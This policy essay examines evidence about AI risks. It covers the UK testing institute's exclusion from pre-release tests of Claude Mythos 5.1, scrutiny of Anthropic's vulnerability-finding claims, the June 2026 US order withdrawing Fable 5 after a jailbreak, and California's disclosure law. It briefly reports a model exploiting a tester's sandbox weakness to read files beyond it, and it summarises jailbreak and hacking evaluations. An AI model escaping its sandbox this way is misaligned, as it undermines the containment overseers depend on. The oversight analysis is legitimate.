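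Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a chapter on chemical and biological risks but lists no section on nuclear or radiological ones. Readers can't tell from it whether the tests for those risks ended or continued without being mentioned. A legislator could find out with one question, without revealing any nuclear secrets.

### What CAISI publishes

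CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its joint report with AISI examined the biological abilities and safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024), the Center for AI Policy interpreted the results as showing significant shortcomings in both. The centre campaigned for AI regulation, so it had a reason to find the results alarming, but it could at least cite results about a specific company's product.

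In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that judged models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek weaker and less secure than American ones. The conclusion suited an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI, but sceptics didn't have to trust CAISI's motives, because anyone could download DeepSeek's models and run similar tests. CAISI's tests of unreleased American models are much harder to repeat, because developers provide the models to CAISI by agreement and outsiders cannot get them. The White House has not published the framework that governs such testing.

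### When a developer says no

Sunak boasted in 2023 that AI companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", but the companies could also withdraw that access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although the company had given access to comparable American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

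Anthropic had given no public reason by 10 September. It did say it limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because others might misuse the model's ability to do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work. That explains why a British company could not buy the model, but it hardly explains why a British government laboratory could not test it. Ticong points out that AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in a similar way.

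Other explanations are possible. The US government may have discouraged the company, or Anthropic may have been more cautious after AISI's August incident, which had led it to pause some outside cyber tests. Anthropic may also have resented the publicity. No public evidence favours any of these explanations over the others.

AISI mainly lost time. Anthropic had previously given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions the public never saw, and internal security information. It had changed its defences in response to their findings. AISI could presumably still examine Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards and went on general release the same day. But after launch, attackers can find the same holes as testers.

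The British government responded mildly in public. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in the House of Commons, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also quotes the Cabinet Office, which said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, before its release. In private, officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

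Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called a British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. McBride argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision to skip the British tests a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. If Brundage is right, replacing British testers with American ones makes the testing worse even if the Americans are just as honest.

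Whether the refusal is evidence about the model depends on why developers refuse. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw that AISI would find. If developers withheld half of the flawed models and only 5% of the sound ones, a withheld model would have a 53% chance of being flawed. If they withheld models because of pressure from Washington, they would withhold flawed and sound models at the same rate, and the chance would stay at 10%.

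Mythos 5.1 looks closer to the second case. Anthropic reportedly let American organisations test it, and published a system card of more than 200 pages with some unflattering results. For example, the model exploited a weakness in an outside tester's sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to read files beyond it. However, according to the card, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, the arrangement Sunak had wanted to get away from.

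Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that depends on developers volunteering their models "has no teeth". Compulsory testing would stop developers from choosing which models a tester sees, but Britain would find it hard to enforce against an American company that could decline to sell there. Ministers would also still decide what the public hears about the results.

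Sunak wanted AISI to help attract jobs and investment, and a government that needs a developer's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. A published British warning about an American company's model is therefore fairly strong evidence of danger, because the government had something to lose by publishing it. A lack of warnings is weaker evidence of safety. It could mean that AISI found nothing, it found something the developer fixed, the result is still secret, or AISI never received the model.

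## Claude Mythos Preview and its undisclosed software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser".

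More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic kept the details secret. Unlike the results of NNSA's nuclear tests, this evidence was supposed to come out within months. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) promised to publish the withheld documents no more than 135 days after Anthropic reported each flaw to the software's developers.

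### What Anthropic published in April

Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could repair widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It also published some evidence straight away:

| Subject | Public in April | Not public in April |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | A few patched examples, in software such as OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux | Details of more than 99% of the flaws |
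| Accuracy | Human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports | How many of the model's reports were false alarms |
| Comparisons | Test scores for Mythos Preview and other AI models | A systematic comparison with existing security tools |
| Users | 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase | The names of more than 40 other organisations |

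One of the tests, CyberGym, uses known flaws in real software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%.

The best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported that it was the most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD in about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 altogether and produced several dozen other findings. They conceded that some of their other claims were "difficult to verify", and published hash commitments, short codes that will let readers check later that nobody has altered the hidden documents.

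### What Congress saw

OpenAI was also restricting access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with hacking skills. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, the same week NCITE showed its members models without safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the companies discussed their new models, the risk to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American AI. Nobody told Axios what evidence the staff had seen. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement", and the chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings helped Congress ask the right questions.

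In May, Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos Preview live to the committee's members. An aide who attended told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*) that the demonstration "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies. A second person said members discussed competition with China, safeguards and the risk to water systems, and asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department was affecting agencies' use of its models. Neither person mentioned questions about false alarms or other tools.

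The demonstration presumably showed that the model could work through the flaws Anthropic had chosen, but members could not learn from it how often the model failed. The aide's conclusion also suited Anthropic, which wanted government customers and was in a dispute with one of them.

General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), briefed Senators Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, on Mythos. The NSA reportedly had access to the model. Since Rudd wasn't selling it, the public could have found his attestation more credible than Anthropic's own. But Warner gave no details of the briefing, so the public learned only that it had taken place.

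### What the sceptics asked for

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie said Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". They asked how often the model's unfiltered output reported flaws in sound code, because researchers had found that similar models which catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible but nonexistent ones in code that developers have already fixed. They also called for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures. Heidy Khlaaf had asked for false-alarm rates too, and for a comparison with existing security tools.

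Tom's Hardware called the model a sales pitch and objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. The bigger problems were that Anthropic sent its reviewers the reports it considered most severe, and that their 89% agreement on severity doesn't measure how many reports were false alarms. If Anthropic had picked the 198 reports at random, the agreement figure would have been accurate to within about four percentage points.

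Davi Ottenheimer complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that Claude Mythos Preview's 244-page system card had no count of the flaws, no breakdown by severity, no false-alarm rate and no list of flaws that vendors had confirmed as new.

Other sceptics doubted that the model was much of an advance. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who reported that small, cheap models had "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. It also cites Philo Groves's point that the model's attacks on the Firefox browser worked only with certain security features turned off.

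Khlaaf's remaining charge was that the secrecy served Anthropic's image. The company gave up some sales by holding the model back, but partners would still pay for it once their free credits ran out. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic was keen to sell to big companies and governments, and the announcement was likely to impress both. The promises to publish were better evidence of danger than the announcement, because they would have embarrassed a company that was bluffing.

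Anthropic defended its secrecy mainly by arguing that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. On false alarms, Carlini and colleagues said they had concentrated on a type of flaw that an automatic tool can confirm, and had not yet found a false alarm in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Anthropic published its first progress report on 22 May, halfway through the promised 90 days, and included some of the figures the sceptics had asked for.

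### Skill at attacking systems

AISI had tested the model by then, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

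Nobody defended the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same task in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to show that six is a real improvement on the earlier version's three. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

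The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, which mostly measure how well models exploit flaws they have been told about. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of it. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had either used an early version of Mythos Preview or relied on tests that were too easy to separate them.

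In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts at the same exercise. Groves's objection does not undermine this result. Security features were turned off, so the count is a poor measure of the danger to Firefox users, but Mythos Preview still did much better than the earlier model.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attacks had concerned them most and was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted it. So outside testers have largely confirmed the central claim behind the restricted release without seeing the secret flaws.

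### Whether the flaws were real

In May, Anthropic (2026) opened a public dashboard of the flaws its models had found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Six security firms that it had hired reviewed some of the findings, and it reported many to maintainers, the people who look after each project. The figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview:

| Anthropic's figures | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
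|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Share of reviewed candidates judged valid | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Flaws patched by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |

By November the firms had judged 6,009 candidates valid, so the model and related models had almost certainly found thousands of real flaws. This only partly answers Schneier and Lie, who wanted the error rate for unfiltered output. The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritized those that looked most serious. In the process Carlini and colleagues describe, a second copy of the model had also removed reports it classified as mistaken or trivial. The error rate Anthropic has published is therefore for filtered output.

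The definition of "valid" is also broad: according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The company considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. Patches are also more independent evidence, because Anthropic pays the security firms, while a volunteer maintainer has little reason to spend time fixing a flaw that doesn't exist.

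Some of the strongest confirmation came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. According to Anthropic's May progress report, a second page titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The report also says the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model's false-alarm rate was better than that of human testers.

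### Whether they were severe

Anthropic's claims about severity were less accurate. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. They judged 1,587 valid but rated only 1,094 of those high or critical, downgrading 31% of the valid flaws. In April, reviewers had disagreed with the model's exact rating in only 11% of the first 198 reports. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so the early reports were probably not typical of later ones.

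Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may understate flaws in their own work, but their judgment of which parts of their software an attacker can reach is also more reliable than a model's.

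The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws could still be right. In May Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, by applying the reviewers' confirmation rate to all the findings it had rated that highly. Anthropic also said the partners had found more than 10,000 in their own systems, but outsiders cannot check most of those.

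### How many have been fixed

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has tracked Project Glasswing since it began. In November he published a critical review based on the ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger lists the findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026) summarises his count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of 7,349 entries, the ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. The rest were 1,654 duplicates, 419 findings Anthropic had withdrawn and 193 it had not yet reported.

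The count of 217 is correct but probably understates the number of repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with the dashboard, which on the same day showed 629 flaws that maintainers had patched, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Anthropic for recording only 15 more fixes in two months, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

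Even on the larger count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. In May Anthropic had attributed the few patches to the short time since its reports, unannounced repairs and overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. The first reason still partly applied in November, since at least 2,770 of the 4,866 outstanding reports had been added to the ledger after early September. But if most of the flaws had been urgent, maintainers would probably have repaired more of them by then.

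The maintainers' workload had also grown because Anthropic was checking less before it sent reports. In April it said contractors were validating every report first. By November it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this independent check, including some to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

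Garrity also used a separate count of CVEs, the standard public identifiers for software flaws. In April VulnCheck could credit only 40 to Anthropic's researchers, and one explicitly to Project Glasswing. By November it attributed 442 to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs issued that year. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

Only two of the flaws were exploited, which Garrity takes as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic set up the project so that maintainers could repair flaws before attackers learned of them. If that worked, there would be few attacks even if the flaws were dangerous.

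### Whether older tools could have found them

The sceptics had a stronger case for doubting that Mythos Preview was a great advance in finding flaws. It reported five flaws as confirmed in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. The maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted one, of low severity. Other AI tools had already scanned the code, and Stenberg saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than they had.

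Later reports to curl were not much better. Of the 34 that Stenberg had published by November, he had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine. These results are far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but curl is an unusually hard test because so many people and tools have already searched it for flaws.

Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than the 2025 average. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching at the time, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI therefore could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a given amount of money. It thought the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

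The experiments with cheap models do not settle this either. The testers gave the models code containing flaws that Anthropic had already found, and recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. A model that flagged all code as faulty would pass such a test, so the testers would also need to test the models on sound code and report the false alarms. They could run the experiments only because Anthropic had published a few examples.

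### What outsiders still cannot check

Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's claim about "every major operating system and web browser". The public record includes flaws in Linux, OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Firefox, but the dashboard covers only open-source software. Cornelißen points out that if a partner such as Microsoft finds and quietly fixes a flaw in its own product, the flaw does not appear on the dashboard.

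Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available in April, so nobody can directly test whether doing so would have caused severe harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and no cyber catastrophe followed, but Epoch AI found that model considerably weaker than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. Anthropic has since moved on to stronger models, including Mythos 5, which was unavailable for a time because of US export controls, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

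The largest group of undisclosed findings has no publication date. On 16 November Anthropic cut the time it allows before disclosing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). But that period, which Carlini and colleagues set out in April, begins only when Anthropic reports a flaw, and at the start of November it had yet to report nearly 33,000 candidate flaws to anyone who could fix them.

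## The June 2026 order to withdraw two Claude models

In April 2026 Anthropic asked officials to rely largely on its word about the dangers of a new model. In June the US government made the company withdraw two later models on the grounds that they threatened national security, and this time the government withheld the evidence.

On 2 June President Donald Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says officials would have up to 30 days for classified tests, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Taking part was voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under the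 order.

The government had not yet set up these tests when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations.

### From release to withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies contacted officials that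 evening or the next morning, but did not name them or describe their evidence. If those companies were passing on Amazon's finding, their warnings gave officials no independent evidence.

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials told reporters they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had cited a "national security threat" and given no details.

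The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

### Why Commerce did not have to show its evidence

Commerce used export law, which controls what American companies send abroad. The department normally reviews export licence applications with other departments, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee in July that such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had not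 gone through interagency review (S&P Global (2026)).

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the order relied on two legal grounds. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for an export when it sees an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use it. Officials make that judgement themselves and can deliver it privately, so Commerce did not first have to convince a court, Congress or the public that Fable 5 was dangerous. Anthropic had to obey at once or risk criminal and civil penalties.

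Lawyers doubted that export law covered the order. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not the model itself, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay adds that the rule on military intelligence applies to specific countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered citizens of every foreign country. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the last controls a week later, which left a court less reason to examine the evidence behind them.

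### The reasons that emerged

At first the government published neither the order, nor the reason for it, nor its legal basis, as Just Security pointed out. Reporters then obtained the letter, and officials began to explain themselves, often anonymously. They gave several reasons, each of which would need different evidence to support it:

| Reason for the order | Who gave it | What outsiders could check |
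|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get the models | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in the letter | Very little, since the letter described no particular military use |
| Fable 5 had a jailbreak | Sacks, in a public post | Amazon's report, if they could get a copy |
| The models were more capable than any rival, and the government's own systems were not ready | An unnamed official | The models' test scores, but not the state of the government's systems |
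| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources | Nothing |

Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the first reason from a copy of the letter. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays the last from Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. If officials did have evidence of that access, protecting a foreign intelligence source would be a good reason to hide it from the public, but it is harder to see why they wouldn't warn the company that could block the users.

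The jailbreak may have been only the trigger for the order. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China.

The NSA also had its own reasons to fear the model. Senator Mark Warner had earlier given no details of a briefing on Mythos by the agency's head, General Joshua Rudd. On 11 June, Warner said Rudd had told him that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* takes the remark from The Economist. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press, more mildly, that Mythos had found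 flaws in classified systems within hours during a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the official did not say Mythos had exploited them. Unlike Warner, the public could not ask Rudd which account was right.

Either version would be a stronger reason for caution than anything reporters learned about Amazon's finding. But both versions concern Mythos without the safeguards Anthropic had put on Fable 5, so whether either justified withdrawing Fable 5 depends on how well those safeguards worked.

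### What Amazon had found

Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had found software flaws by asking questions that people defending a system would normally ask. Anthropic chose her to read the report, which weakens her endorsement a little, but she gave a specific reason that another expert who had the report could dispute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, but their support is weaker evidence than her assessment unless they had read the report too.

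Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, described a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, disclosed the less reassuring fact that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same, which is the comparison that matters for uplift. It reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

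If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and its post did not include the prompts readers would need to repeat the tests. But once Anthropic had blocked the technique, nobody had much security reason to withhold the prompts, especially if the flaws were as minor and well known as Anthropic said.

The government could reply that these particular flaws did not matter. Amazon had got past one of the safeguards within days of the release, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opened up a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. An official who believed what Rudd had told Warner might reasonably want to act before that happened. But officials had apparently already accepted the risk. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had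 helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the government's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could settle whether Anthropic's summary is accurate by publishing its own assessment.

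Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had asked Lutnick for this kind of information in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know the factual basis for the risk of military use, who had tested the model, and whether unrestricted models could do the same things. They asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy alone would not have been a good reason to refuse them.

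### The return of the models, and GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

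If the jailbreak was the real danger, the repair would explain why the models returned. But the unnamed official who said the government's systems were not ready also expected those systems to be secure within a few weeks. Access was restored after about two and a half weeks, so the timing fits both explanations.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July. Two weeks before the request, an official had told Axios that no other company's model posed the same risk as Mythos, because none was as capable. The public could not tell whether GPT-5.6 was as capable as Mythos or whether officials had started asking for limits on less capable models.

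OpenAI's experience is some evidence against the theory that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon that winter over military uses of its models. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to delay its launch. But the government asked OpenAI before the launch, whereas it ordered Anthropic to withdraw models that were already out. OpenAI also had good reason to agree, having just seen what could happen to a company that didn't. S&P Global quotes Kessler telling Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

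### The unpublished testing framework

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework for these tests on 1 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the White House has described the contents only in general terms and has not named the participating companies. Presumably the officials who run the framework have read it, and so have at least some developers, since *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the government was working on the secret measures with companies.

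*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing a month after the White House finished the framework, and a ban on sharing would explain the lack of testing.

Several groups have tried to get the document. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a public-records request in August for the framework, the names of the companies and the legal authority behind the framework, and sued on 1 September to enforce the request. Semafor reported in September that organisations on the American left and right had written a joint letter calling for the framework's release. In October two Democratic senators asked how much influence the industry had had over it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press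 White House on still-secret AI framework*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. The executive order calls for classified tests, and an adversary who read them could learn which abilities worry the NSA and perhaps which American systems are weak. Developers who saw the questions could also train their models to pass. Officials may need to act on a jailbreak before attackers hear of it, which is hard to do through public rulemaking.

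None of this requires secrecy about who must submit a model, who decides, how long they have or how a company can appeal. Publishing those rules and naming the companies would not show an attacker how to do anything. The government might withhold the names if it had promised the companies confidentiality, but that would protect the companies more than the public.

Critics say that without such rules nobody can judge whether a decision was fair. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but argues that the June order followed no formal test or agreed threshold, so it was hard to tell whether the administration was concerned about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, allows that the order may have been legitimate,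 but warns that a president could use the same secret process to give one political party early access to a model, or to hold back a competitor of a company his family had invested in. Outside the left, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that the voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress worried that the order would make AI companies less open with the government. If a developer expects to lose a product after giving a frank warning, it has a reason to give fewer warnings, and officials would then have less evidence the next time.

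Secrecy also makes the government's approvals hard to interpret. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and officials restrict 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. A restricted model would then have a 64% chance of being dangerous, and an approved one about 2%. If officials decided on political grounds unrelated to danger, the chance would be 10% in both cases. People who cannot see the tests or the rules do not know which process produced a decision, so they cannot tell how much the order against Fable 5 should worry them or how much the approval of GPT-5.6 should reassure them.

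## California's law on what AI developers must publish

When the federal government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, no published rule set out what evidence officials had to show. California already had a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and summarise the results. The state adopted it in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill and asked for rules based on evidence.

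### How much evidence a law needs

The vetoed bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required developers to work out whether their most advanced models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. It would also have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down, according to Mission Local. Eight of California's members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. The letter said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had led to mass casualties or weapons (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

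That was a fair description of the public evidence in 2024. The trials that RAND and OpenAI published that January found no significant help from AI with planning a biological attack, and Anthropic's more worrying study was private.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a disaster, but that a state-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. In a statement released through the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

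In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Their argument addresses the danger of acting too early, which is one half of the International AI Safety Report's evidence dilemma. But waiting helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime.

Casper and colleagues doubt that the evidence will come out without prompting, because developers hold much of it and choose what to release. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and management choices behind it. A legislator looking for evidence on that kind of failure would have found little, even though more existed.

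The same paper compares calls for more evidence with the doubts that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries spread to delay regulation. It also notes that five of the essay's 17 authors had industry ties that the essay did not disclose. The ties are a reason to read the essay with some care, but neither they nor the comparison refutes it. An argument that tobacco companies used in bad faith can still be sound when applied to AI.

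The two camps are closer on policy than this suggests. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that help people find and study risks, and the essay's high standard applied only to highly committal policies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues themselves recommended "evidence-generating policy" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which Newsom had requested in the month of the veto. They also wanted policymakers to count predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as harms that had already happened.

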